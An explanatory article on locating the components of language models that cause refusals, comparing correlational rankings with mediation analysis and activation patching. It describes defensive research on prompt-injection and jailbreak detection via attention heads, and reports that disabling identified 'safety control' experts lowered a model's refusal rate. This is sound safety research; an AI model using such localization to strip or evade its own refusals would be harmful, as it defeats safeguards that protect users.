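# When correlational attribution misidentifies which model components cause safe behavior

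## Components, refusals and the question of what causes them

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the models behind chat assistants to decline certain requests. When a user asks such a model how to make a nerve agent, it will usually answer with something like "I can't help with that." Safety localization is the attempt to find which parts of a model cause refusals and other safe behavior. It is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. Researchers have to find these parts by experiment because nobody wrote the refusal into the model by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field, that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

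A team that knew which parts of a model cause refusals could monitor those parts while the model runs and raise an alarm when a harmful request fails to activate them. It could also protect them when somebody trains the model further for another purpose, or repair them if that training damages them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring and modification among the field's main goals. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a survey organized around the sequence in its title, in which finding the responsible parts comes before trying to change them. If the first step identifies the wrong parts, any monitoring or modification based on it will target the wrong parts too.

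### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with the same basic design. For every token the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. This running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, who leave out a normalization step, layer $l$ updates the stream $x$ in two stages:

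$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + h^l_{\text{attn}}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + h^l_{\text{ffn}}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

The first added term comes from the layer's attention heads and the second from its feed-forward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each position it scores the tokens so far for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds to the stream a weighted mix of what it extracts from those tokens. In the nerve-agent request, a head may bring information about the chemical to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. The MLP processes each position separately, and its units are neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream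 and passes it through a nonlinear function. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation, which scales a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) puts the number of heads in a transformer in the hundreds and the number of neurons orders of magnitude higher.

Each component only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is a sum of contributions, and researchers can calculate each one. But what a later head or neuron adds depends on what earlier ones have added, so removing one early head changes many other terms in the sum. The size of a head's own term is therefore a poor guide to how much the answer depends on that head.

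Neurons and heads are convenient units, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This property is called polysemanticity, and Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads have it too. Many studies therefore work with directions in activation space, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers in the stream. If $r$ is a vector of length one that describes the pattern, the dot product $x \cdot r$ measures how strongly the pattern is present. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) obtain refusal directions by averaging the stream over prompts that call for a refusal and subtracting its average over harmless prompts. To remove a direction during a run, they replace $x$ with $x - (x \cdot r)\,r$, which leaves everything at right angles to $r$ unchanged. A "component" can be a neuron, a head, a direction, a whole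 layer, or any other part of the model that researchers can measure and alter separately.

Mixture-of-experts models have a further kind. In place of a single MLP, a layer of such a model has many parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, describe the standard procedure. From the token's vector $x$ the router computes one score $s_i$ per expert. It keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores, a step known as top-k selection, and converts their scores into routing weights $g_i$ that sum to one. If $S$ is the set of selected experts and $E_i(x)$ the output of expert $i$, the layer's output is

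$$h = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}$$

For each token, only the experts that the router selects run, along with any shared experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Yoon and colleagues use, has 48 layers with 128 experts each and selects 8 per layer, so a single token passes through 384 of 6,144 experts. GPT-OSS-20B selects 4 of 32 per layer. Larger models have more experts per layer, and *Tying the Loop* (2026) gives 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi-K2. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that shared experts, which some designs include, process every token regardless of routing. Counting how often the router selects each expert therefore gives no information about shared experts.

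Whether an expert is selected is separate from how much weight it receives. In the GPT-OSS model that *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) examines, the top-ranked expert has on average 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. Each of the four selected experts therefore supplies close to a quarter of the mixture, and an analysis that records only the top one leaves out about three quarters of it.

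### How studies count refusals

This research usually measures safe behavior by the refusal rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model declines. To compute it, a person or a program has to judge whether each response is a refusal.

The simplest way to detect refusals is keyword matching. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of needless refusals on harmless tasks, a response counted as a refusal if it opened with one of a short list of phrases, including "sorry", "i cannot" and "it is not ethical". This method is easy to run and reproduce, but it depends on stock wording. It would count a full answer as a refusal if the answer opened with a sympathetic "Sorry to hear that". It would also miss refusals that start later in the response, such as "I can help with writing, but I cannot write fake reviews", an example from *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026). Some models avoid refusal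 phrases altogether. *Refusal Steering* (2025) documents Chinese models that respond to politically sensitive prompts by changing the subject, leaving information out or giving a state-aligned account.

The alternative is to have a judge read the whole response. The judge can be a classifier built for the purpose or a general language model given instructions. Joad and colleagues compared both approaches with human labels on responses to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a test set that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. On the 401 responses where all three annotators agreed, a classifier called WildGuard matched the human label 96.3% of the time and phrase matching 90.0%. Over all the responses, WildGuard matched the majority label 89.5% of the time. The drop comes from the responses that annotators disagreed about, and no detector could have matched every annotator on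 those. In one, the user asks how to "annihilate" bed bugs, and the model says it can't give specific pest control advice because it is an AI, then offers general information anyway.

Judges also differ in what they measure. LlamaGuard-3 classifies unsafe content, and a response can contain no unsafe content without being a refusal, so a drop in "unsafe responses" is a different result from a rise in "refusals", even when a paper treats them as the same. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) used both LlamaGuard-3 and phrase matching to measure refusals on harmless prompts. LlamaGuard-3 usually found fewer refusals than phrase matching for fine-tuned models, but it found more for a base model, which has no instruction training (3.2% against 0.4%). This fits the fact that a base model does not reliably decline in the standard phrases.

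Both methods need the model to write out a response, which is slow when testing thousands of components one by one. Many studies therefore use first-token refusal probability. They run the model once on the prompt and add up the probability it gives to tokens that typically open a refusal. *SDialog* (2025) illustrates why this can work. Llama-3 8B Instruct starts most of its refusals with "I", but its responses to harmless requests start in various ways, and even the most likely first token, "Here", has an average probability of only 0.26. The list of tokens has to suit the model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses "I" for Llama-3.1-8B but adds "As" for Qwen3-8B, which often begins with "As a language model".

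The probability of a particular opening can be a poor measure of refusal. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, scored prompts for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by the probability that the response would open with "I can't". The model declined 62.7% of the harmful prompts, but this probability was low even for prompts it refused, so a low score does not show that the model will comply. The measure can also mislead localization. If removing a component changed the model's usual opening from "I can't" to "Unfortunately", the score would show a large loss of refusal even though the model still refused. Researchers therefore need to check components that rank high by this measure on full responses.

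Refusal is only one form of safe behavior. A model can also respond to a dangerous request with a warning, a referral to a helpline or a safer alternative, and *Refusal-Gated Decoding* counts none of these as declining unless the model also says no. Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. Joad and colleagues include refusals of requests that are incomplete or that ask for something the model cannot do, such as drawing a picture. A component that produces "I can't" in all of these cases would be better described as a refusal component than as a safety component.

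### Three levels of causal question

Once researchers can measure refusal, they can ask how a component relates to it, which can mean several things. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability research should state its claims in the language of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactual, in which evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next, and take refusal as their worked example.

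At the level of association, researchers only observe the model. They run it on many prompts, record the activity $h$ at some layer, and note whether the model refused ($y = 1$) or complied ($y = 0$). If the activity helps predict the outcome, so that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, then refusal is decodable from the layer. This does not show that the layer computes the refusal, because earlier layers might encode a confounder, which is some other concept that affects both the recorded activity and the response. For example, the topic of weapons might activate a neuron and, by a separate route, lead to a refusal. The neuron would then track refusals closely, but removing it would not change them.

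At the level of intervention, researchers change a component's activity during a run and let the rest of the computation follow. They compare the ordinary probability of refusal, $p(y)$, with $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, the probability when they set the activity to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$. Setting it to zero or an average removes the component's contribution and is called ablation. Activation patching sets it to the component's activity on a different prompt. If the two probabilities differ, intervening on the component changes refusal under the conditions of the test. The difference also rules out the weapons-topic explanation, because the researchers, rather than the topic, set the neuron's activity.

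Joshi and colleagues note that such a result may not carry over to a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, and does not show that the component is *the* refusal mechanism. If copying a head's activity from a refused prompt into a run on a harmless one makes the model refuse, that activity is sufficient for refusal in this setting. But the model may have other pathways that would do the same, and it may still refuse harmful requests without this head. Joshi and colleagues place claims of necessity on the third level because they concern what a particular run would have produced without the component.

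The third level, the counterfactual, concerns a single observed run. Suppose a jailbreak $x_0$ produced activity $h_0$ and the model complied. The counterfactual question is whether the model would have refused if the activity had been $\tilde{h}$ instead. Even a well-founded yes applies only to that run. Pearl's method for answering this question has three steps: infer the background conditions that produced the observed run, make the change, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, standard activation patching carries out only the second step, and most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are claims about interventions.

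This seems too strict for the simplest cases. A doctor cannot give the same patient both the drug and the placebo on the same day, but a researcher can rerun a model with the same weights, prompt and random draws, change one activation, and look at the answer. For a question about one activation in one run, the program determines the background conditions. The difficulty returns with broader questions, such as whether the model would have refused had it recognized the request as harmful. Somebody then has to decide which activations amount to that recognition and what stays fixed when they change. Joshi and colleagues themselves list when patching coincides with a true counterfactual as an open research problem. The distinction between association and intervention does not have this difficulty, because no amount of recorded activity can establish whether a component matters without a change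 to the model or its input.

Published papers often blur these distinctions. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and assigned each claim two levels, one for the method behind it and one for its wording. Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% had wording at a higher level than the method. This figure is uncertain because language models did the annotation, with only moderate agreement among the seven that classified every claim, and because the scheme counts words like "encodes" as strong causal claims even where authors may use them loosely. Excluding cases that rested purely on conventional phrasing lowered the share to 47%. Loose wording also doesn't make a finding false. But in 12.4% of the claims, the wording was two levels above the method. Typically, the study had only recorded activity and shown that it predicts some property, then concluded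 that the model "encodes" that property.

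## How activation and routing scores rank components

A correlational score comes from ordinary runs of the model. Researchers typically run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones and record what each component does, such as a neuron's activation, an attention head's weights or a router's choice of experts. They reduce each component's record to one number and rank the components by it.

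### Differences in neuron activation

The simplest score is the difference between two averages. *SEAL* (2026) uses it for neurons in shared experts, which routing counts cannot rank. If $a_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on prompt $x$, and $D_h$ and $D_b$ are the harmful and harmless prompts, the score is

$$\Delta a_j = \frac{1}{|D_h|}\sum_{x \in D_h} a_j(x) - \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x \in D_b} a_j(x)$$

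A large positive $\Delta a_j$ means that neuron $j$ is more active on harmful prompts. Within a shared expert, *SEAL* selects the neurons whose absolute value $|\Delta a_j|$ is more than two standard deviations above the mean of these absolute values. Because the rule ignores sign, the "safety-critical" set can include neurons that are more active on harmless prompts.

*SEAL* describes safety-critical neurons as sparse, at about 3% of the total, but this small share is not evidence that safe behavior depends on few neurons. This kind of cut-off nearly always selects a small percentage. Even if the differences were pure noise, normally distributed around zero, it would select about 4.5% of the neurons.

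A few extreme activations can also produce a large difference in means. If a neuron is silent on 199 of 200 harmful prompts and has an activation of 100 on the last one, its average is 0.5, the same as that of a neuron with a steady 0.5 on all of them. Cohen's $d$ corrects for this by dividing the difference by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much the activation varies within each set:

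$$d_j = \frac{\bar a_{j,h} - \bar a_{j,b}}{s_j}, \qquad s_j^2 = \frac{(n_h - 1)\,s_{j,h}^2 + (n_b - 1)\,s_{j,b}^2}{n_h + n_b - 2}$$

If both neurons are silent on 200 harmless prompts, the erratic one gets a $d$ of about 0.1, while the steady one gets a very high value. The standardized score can also mislead, because a neuron that barely varies can get a high $d$ from a negligible difference in activation. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) guard against both problems by selecting neurons that show both a large activation gap and strong statistical separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

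They ran this selection separately for each language, using translations of the same prompts. The lists for widely used languages such as English overlapped more than the lists for languages with little training data. Refusals may depend on different neurons in different languages, or each list may contain neurons that respond to harmful vocabulary in one language and have little to do with refusing. The scores are compatible with both explanations.

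### Probe weights

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from the activations of all the neurons in a layer. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, train one per layer to tell harmful from harmless prompts. They first record each neuron's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, because only a few words may reveal the harmful intent and an average over all tokens would dilute them. With $\tilde h(x)$ for the list of these maxima, the probe's estimate that the prompt is harmful is

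$$p(x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot \tilde h(x) + b\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the weight $w_i$ becomes the score of neuron $i$. Behrouzi and colleagues standardize the weights within each layer and keep neurons with unusually large positive ones. The practice is current. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), published in November, uses layer-wise probes to pick "safety-associated" neurons in five code-writing models, then tracks those neurons while further training on harmful data weakens the models' refusals.

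Unlike a difference in means, a neuron's probe weight depends on the other neurons in the layer. Suppose two neurons always have identical activations. The probe's predictions depend only on the sum of their weights, so training can divide that sum between them in any way. The common penalty on squared weights divides it equally, which gives each neuron a lower score than it would have alone. A penalty on absolute weights can give one of them a weight of zero. A neuron with a low weight may therefore still carry a lot of information about harm.

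The labels in these probes describe the prompt, and the calculation does not use the model's response. A neuron that detects harmful requests would therefore score well even if the model answered all of them.

### Attention weights

For attention heads, the usual record is where each head's attention goes. Much of this work concerns prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in material the model is only supposed to process, such as a web page. *Attention Tracker* (2024) looks for heads whose attention moves away from the developer's instruction when an attack is present. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the formula in that method's public code. For each head, $A(I)$ is the total attention from the last token of the prompt to the instruction, $A(D)$ is the total attention to the data, and the focus score is

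$$FS = \frac{A(I)}{A(I) + A(D)}$$

A head ranks high if its average focus score is much lower on attacked inputs than on normal ones. As *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* points out, this rule assumes that only shifts away from the instruction are useful for spotting attacks. A head that attends more to the instruction during an attack therefore does not rank high. *DETAM* (2025) instead compares attention in runs where the model resisted a jailbreak with attention in runs where it gave in, so its score relates to the model's response.

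The focus score needs no extra runs because the model already computes attention weights. But the weights show only where a head reads from, and a head that attends closely to the instruction may add almost nothing to the residual stream. Because the score is a ratio, it also doesn't show how much total attention the head gives to the instruction and data. A head that gives 75% of its attention to the instruction and 25% to the data has a focus score of 0.75, as does a head that gives them 1.5% and 0.5% and gives the other 98% to formatting tokens.

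### Before and after safety training

A contrast between harmful and harmless prompts mixes harmfulness with every other difference between the two sets. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, keep the text the same and compare two versions of the model. One version has training only in following instructions, and the other has additional training to prefer harmless responses. The first version writes a response to each prompt. Both versions then process the same prompt and response, and the researchers compare each neuron's activation at every response token. The change score of neuron $i$ is the root mean square of the differences over all $N$ response tokens:

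$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(a_{i,t}^{\text{before}} - a_{i,t}^{\text{after}}\big)^2}$$

Squaring the changes in activation removes their sign, so a neuron that rises by 0.3 on half of the tokens and falls by 0.3 on the other half scores 0.3, although its average change is zero.

This method requires both versions of the model, and neuron $i$ must play the same role in each. Chen and colleagues ensured this with training that only rescales activations and leaves the original weights unchanged. Developers often retrain all the weights instead, and the paper does not establish how that would affect the result.

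Both versions process identical text, so a difference in topic cannot produce a high score, but causes other than safety can. If training alters an early neuron, many later neurons change because their input has changed, whether or not they affect the response. Safety training may also alter the tone and length of responses as well as willingness to help. When Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with training data for helpfulness, the resulting ranking of neurons correlated strongly with the safety ranking. Rankings from training on reasoning or information extraction correlated much less with the safety ranking. The score seems to identify neurons that change when a model learns to be a better assistant in general, including a safer one.

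### Routing frequency

In mixture-of-experts models, researchers can count the tokens for which the router selects each expert. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, divide this count by the number of tokens in each set and subtract one rate from the other. They call the result the risk difference:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{A_i^{(1)}}{N^{(1)}} - \frac{A_i^{(2)}}{N^{(2)}}$$

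Here $A_i$ is the number of tokens for which the router selected expert $i$, and $N$ is the total number of tokens. In an invented example, a layer has 128 experts and the router selects 8 per token, so even routing would give each expert 6.25% of the tokens. The harmful prompts contain 4,000 tokens and the harmless ones 5,000.

| Expert | Count, harmful | Count, harmless | Rate, harmful | Rate, harmless | Harmful minus harmless |
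|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 400 | 25% | 8% | +17 points |
| B | 2,880 | 2,850 | 72% | 57% | +15 points |
| C | 40 | 5 | 1% | 0.1% | +0.9 points |

Expert B's two counts are almost equal, and its higher rate on harmful prompts appears only after dividing the counts by the number of tokens. Expert C is ten times as likely to process a harmful token as a harmless one, so a ratio of the rates would rank it first. The risk difference ranks it far below the others because this score tends to rank frequently used experts higher, and it can therefore miss a specialist that the router rarely uses.

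The choice of tokens matters as much as the formula. Fayyaz and colleagues present each harmful prompt twice, once followed by a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" and once by a harmful answer, and count only the tokens of the reply. This keeps the request constant, unlike a comparison of harmful with harmless prompts, but the two sets of replies share little vocabulary. An expert that handles apologies would score high because the refusals are full of them. The model is also processing a supplied refusal instead of generating its own, so whether to refuse is already settled in the tokens being counted.

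*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* avoids that problem by counting over the last five tokens of the prompt, before any reply. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, this gives 1,000 tokens per set. The count includes only the top-ranked expert in each layer, not any others the router selected. The study's reasoning is that an expert responsible for an appreciable part of refusal should show a large difference in routing frequency. This can fail when the router selects an expert equally often on both kinds of prompt but the expert's output differs because its input vector differs. Such an expert could contribute a great deal to refusals and still have a risk difference of zero.

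Small samples also make these rankings less reliable. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, used ten harmful and ten harmless prompts and calculated each expert's share of the selections in its layer. Siddiky linked an expert to one group of prompts if its average share was at least 0.08 for that group and at least 0.05 higher than for the other, choosing both thresholds by inspecting the scores. Of Mixtral's 256 experts, 216 fell below the 0.05 threshold, 22 were linked to harmless prompts and 18 to harmful ones. With so few prompts, chance could account for some of those 40 links, and slightly different thresholds would have given a different list.

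### Routing weight and activation norm

Several other expert scores come from research on pruning, which deletes experts to save memory. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, show that many of them fit one formula. For expert $j$, let $T_j$ be the set of tokens that the router sends to it and $N_j$ their number. On token $t$, $g_{j,t}$ is its routing weight and $\lVert f_{j,t} \rVert$ is its activation norm, the length of its output vector. Then

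$$S_j(b,\alpha,\beta) = \frac{1}{N_j^{\,b}} \sum_{t \in T_j} g_{j,t}^{\,\alpha}\, \lVert f_{j,t} \rVert^{\beta}$$

With all three exponents at zero, the score is routing frequency, as a count. Setting only $\alpha = 1$ gives the sum of the routing weights, and setting only $\beta = 1$ gives the sum of the activation norms. Setting $b = 1$ turns a sum into an average over the tokens that the expert processed, so $(1,1,0)$ is the mean routing weight when the expert is active. *REAP the Experts* (2025) uses $(1,1,1)$, the average of weight times norm, because a frequency count counts all active experts equally and so underrates specialists that contribute a lot on the few tokens they receive.

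The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Suppose the router sends three tokens to one expert, with weights 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 and norms 2, 4 and 1. It sends one token to another expert, with weight 0.5 and norm 6. The first expert ranks higher by frequency (3 against 1), by summed weight (0.6 against 0.5) and by summed norm (7 against 6). The second ranks much higher by the average of weight times norm (3 against about 0.37).

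On a single set of prompts, these scores measure only how much an expert is used or how strongly it responds. A safety score requires a contrast, such as the value on harmful prompts minus the value on harmless ones. Liu and colleagues ranked experts on general web text, code and mathematics, and compared which experts came last on each. The lists differed most for scores that retain routing frequency, and least for average activation norm without routing weights. Frequency is thus especially sensitive to the kind of text, which makes it attractive for detecting a difference between harmful and harmless prompts, but it will also reflect differences in subject and style.

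### Stability selection in SAFEx

A ranking from one sample of prompts may depend partly on which prompts were drawn. *SAFEx* (2025) addresses this with a method based on stability selection, a statistical technique that keeps only the results that recur across repeated samples. Its data consist of harmful requests ("regular"), the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks, and harmless prompts.

For each group, the procedure estimates an activation probability, the share of tokens on which the model uses a given expert. (The formula counts one expert per layer and token, although the models in the study select between two and eight.) The researchers draw several samples of prompts from the group, compute the probabilities in each sample and list the $N$ most active experts. They keep only experts that appear on every list:

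$$E_{\text{top}} = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K} \text{Top-}N\big(p(e \mid X^{(k)})\big)$$

Experts in the stable sets for both regular and jailbreak prompts are then labeled "harmful content identification" experts. Those in the stable set for regular prompts but not for jailbreaks are labeled "safety control" experts, on the reasoning that the model refuses regular requests more often than jailbreaks.

Requiring agreement across samples removes noise. If an expert has a 30% chance of making the list by luck in each of five independent samples, its chance of making all five lists is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, disabling the 12 control experts selected with this requirement lowered the refusal rate by 22 percentage points, compared with 7 points for the 15 experts selected without it.

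But agreement cannot remove an error that every sample shares. The estimated probability for expert $e$ in sample $k$ has three parts:

$$\hat p_k(e) = p(e) + \text{bias}(e) + \text{noise}_k(e)$$

Here $p(e)$ is the probability over harmful requests in general, and the bias comes from differences between the full dataset and such requests. Only the noise changes from sample to sample. If 40% of the prompts in a dataset concern weapons, about 40% of each random sample will too, and an expert that handles weapons vocabulary will appear on every list. *SAFEx* reduces this risk by drawing evenly on several categories of harm and several benchmarks, but it cannot remove bias from features that most benchmark prompts share, such as short, blunt phrasing.

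The definitions of the two roles also introduce a bias, because neither uses the harmless prompts. An expert that activates often on every kind of text would be in the stable sets for both regular harmful prompts and jailbreaks, so it would count as an identifier of harmful content. This is a realistic concern because *SAFEx* finds that activation patterns on harmless prompts resemble those on regular harmful ones. Subtracting the stable set for harmless prompts would have removed such experts.

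The same limit applies to repeated training. Chen and colleagues trained their models five times with different random seeds but the same training data, and found more than 95% overlap between the resulting lists of safety neurons. *Attention Tracker* offers a stronger kind of check because its heads showed a consistent shift in attention across three datasets from different sources, which are less likely to share quirks.

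### Why researchers use these scores, and what they estimate

The main argument for correlational scores is that they take relatively little computation. Llama-2-7B has about 350,000 MLP neurons, and larger models have millions. Running the model once on each of 100 prompts yields a score for every neuron. Removing the neurons one at a time and rerunning the same prompts would take 35 million runs, and testing every pair would be infeasible because there are about 60 billion pairs. Chen and colleagues consider it impractical to test every possible group of neurons, so they use change scores to select 20,000, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the neurons depending on the model, and then test those by intervention. Recording which experts are used takes almost no extra computation, as Fayyaz and colleagues note, because the router selects experts anyway.

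Some evidence also suggests that a score requiring little compute can approximate one requiring more. Liu and colleagues measured exactly how much removing an expert changes a layer's output by masking the expert, letting the router choose a replacement and recalculating the weights. Summing each expert's weighted activation norms from an ordinary run identified mostly the same experts, with an overlap usually around 95% and never much below 85%. This supports using the simpler score to predict changes in a layer's output, but not necessarily in the model's answer, since later layers may be unaffected by the change or offset it.

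Intervening only on the top-ranked components can expose false positives, but it cannot find components that the score missed. For example, a routing-frequency score can miss an expert that is used equally often across the inputs being compared but produces different outputs. Intervening on some low-ranked components as well is a sensible check.

The contrastive scores estimate an association. Let $T$ be 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and let $A$ be a component's activity. The difference in means estimates $E[A \mid T=1] - E[A \mid T=0]$, Cohen's $d$ rescales it, and the risk difference is the same quantity when $A$ records whether the router selected an expert. A probe weight measures the association that remains after the probe accounts for the other neurons. Some studies define $T$ by the response or the model version instead of the prompt. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026),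 in *From Observation to Intervention*, also place routing frequency, mean routing weight and activation norm at the level of association, because all three summarize runs in which nobody removed an expert.

A component's rank can depend on whether the score is meant to predict the type of prompt or the model's response, even when everything else stays the same. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, recorded how each head divided its attention between instruction and data, and trained two probes on these numbers. One predicts whether the prompt contains an injected instruction, and the other predicts whether the model will follow it. The two probes relied on largely different heads. The second probe is more directly about behavior, but a head can predict the response because it reflects what other components have already determined.

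## Mediation: how much of a prompt's effect passes through a component

A component that causes refusals must respond to something in the harmful prompt and must also affect the output. Correlational scores measure only the response to the prompt. Mediation analysis accounts for both by dividing the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. It is a part of causal inference with roots in epidemiology and the social sciences.

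*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease, so the drug affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin. In a language model, the prompt corresponds to the drug, a component's activity to the aspirin, and the response to the patient's health.

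### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let $x = 1$ stand for a harmful prompt and $x = 0$ for a harmless one, and let $M(x)$ be a component's activity on prompt $x$. Then $Y(x, M(x'))$ is the output, such as a score for refusing, when the model processes prompt $x$ but the component has the activity it would have on prompt $x'$. If $x$ and $x'$ are the same, this is an ordinary run. If they differ, it is a nested counterfactual, because it contains one hypothetical value (the component's activity on the other prompt) inside another (the output that would follow). The three effects are

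$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0)) \\
\text{natural direct effect} &= Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0)) \\
\text{natural indirect effect} &= Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))
\end{aligned}$$

The natural direct effect is the change in the model's output when the prompt changes from harmless to harmful but the component keeps its activity from the harmless prompt. The natural indirect effect is the change in output when the prompt stays harmless but the component's activity changes to what it would be on the harmful prompt. These effects are called "natural" because the component takes a value it would have on one of the two prompts, not a level the researcher chose. Pearl points out that an indirect effect has to be defined this way. A researcher can isolate the direct effect by holding the component's activity constant, but there is no variable they could hold constant to block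 the direct route and leave only the indirect one.

In medicine, these quantities are hard to measure. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that if the treatment and the mediator interact, even a trial that randomizes both cannot separate the direct and indirect effects. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) notes that measuring $Y(1, M(0))$ directly would require returning each person to their earlier state after recording the mediator without treatment. With a language model, researchers can simply run the model again.

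Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought the method to language models in a study of gender bias, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When the researchers replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. The total effect, measured as the proportional change in the ratio, was about 93. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron's activation to its value with "man".

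They applied the same method to attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the 10 matched a net result in which some contributions had canceled out.

### A refusal score with three components

A small invented model shows how these effects differ from a correlational score. Suppose that a model refuses when its refusal score $y$ is positive, and that

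$$y = 4B + C - 3$$

The model also has a component $A$, which does not appear in the formula because it has no effect on the score.

| Component | Activity on harmful prompts | Activity on harmless prompts | Change in $y$ per unit of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

On harmful prompts the score is $4(0.5) + 2 - 3 = 1$, and the model refuses. On harmless prompts it is $0 + 2 - 3 = -1$, and the model complies. The total effect is therefore 2.

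Setting $B$ to its harmful-prompt activity of 0.5 on a harmless prompt raises the score from $-1$ to 1. The indirect effect through $B$ is therefore 2, which equals the total effect, and the direct effect that bypasses $B$ is zero. Setting $A$ to its harmful-prompt activity of 3 leaves the score at $-1$, so the indirect effect through $A$ is zero. The indirect effect through $C$ is also zero, because its activity is the same on both kinds of prompt.

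An effect is "direct" only relative to a named component. The effect that bypasses $A$ is 2, but all of it passes through $B$. Some interpretability papers use the word differently. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses "direct effect" to mean the part of a component's influence that reaches the output without going through later layers. By that definition, $B$'s influence on the score is entirely direct, even though the prompt's effect through $B$ is entirely indirect in Pearl's sense.

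### Activation patching in three runs

Activation patching is the practical way to measure an indirect effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. Researchers call the prompt that produces the behavior the clean prompt and the other one the corrupted prompt. In a study of refusal, the harmful prompt is the "clean" one:

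1. Run the model on the harmful prompt and save the component's activity, $M(1)$.
2. Run it on the harmless prompt and record the output, $Y(0, M(0))$.
3. Run it on the harmless prompt again, but replace the component's activity with the saved one. The output is $Y(0, M(1))$.

The natural indirect effect is the output of the third run minus that of the second. Researchers often divide it by the total effect, so that 1 means the patch restored the behavior completely and 0 means it changed nothing. In the example, $B$ scores 1 and the other two components score 0. To test every component, researchers repeat the third run for each one.

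The choice of output measure can hide some effects. Zhang and Nanda found that probabilities can miss components that work against the behavior. For example, a harmless prompt may give refusal a probability of only 0.1%, and a component that works against refusal can barely lower it further. They recommend measuring the difference between two logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. This difference has no lower limit. For refusal, it could be the logit of a typical refusing first token minus that of a typical complying one.

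The choice of prompts determines what the treatment is. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of two prompts that begin with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can reveal components that distinguish the two people, but not components that detect a political leader or prepare the model to name a country, because these have the same activity on both prompts. Component $C$ also has the same activity on a harmful and a harmless prompt, so patching between them gives it a score of zero even though the model could not refuse without it.

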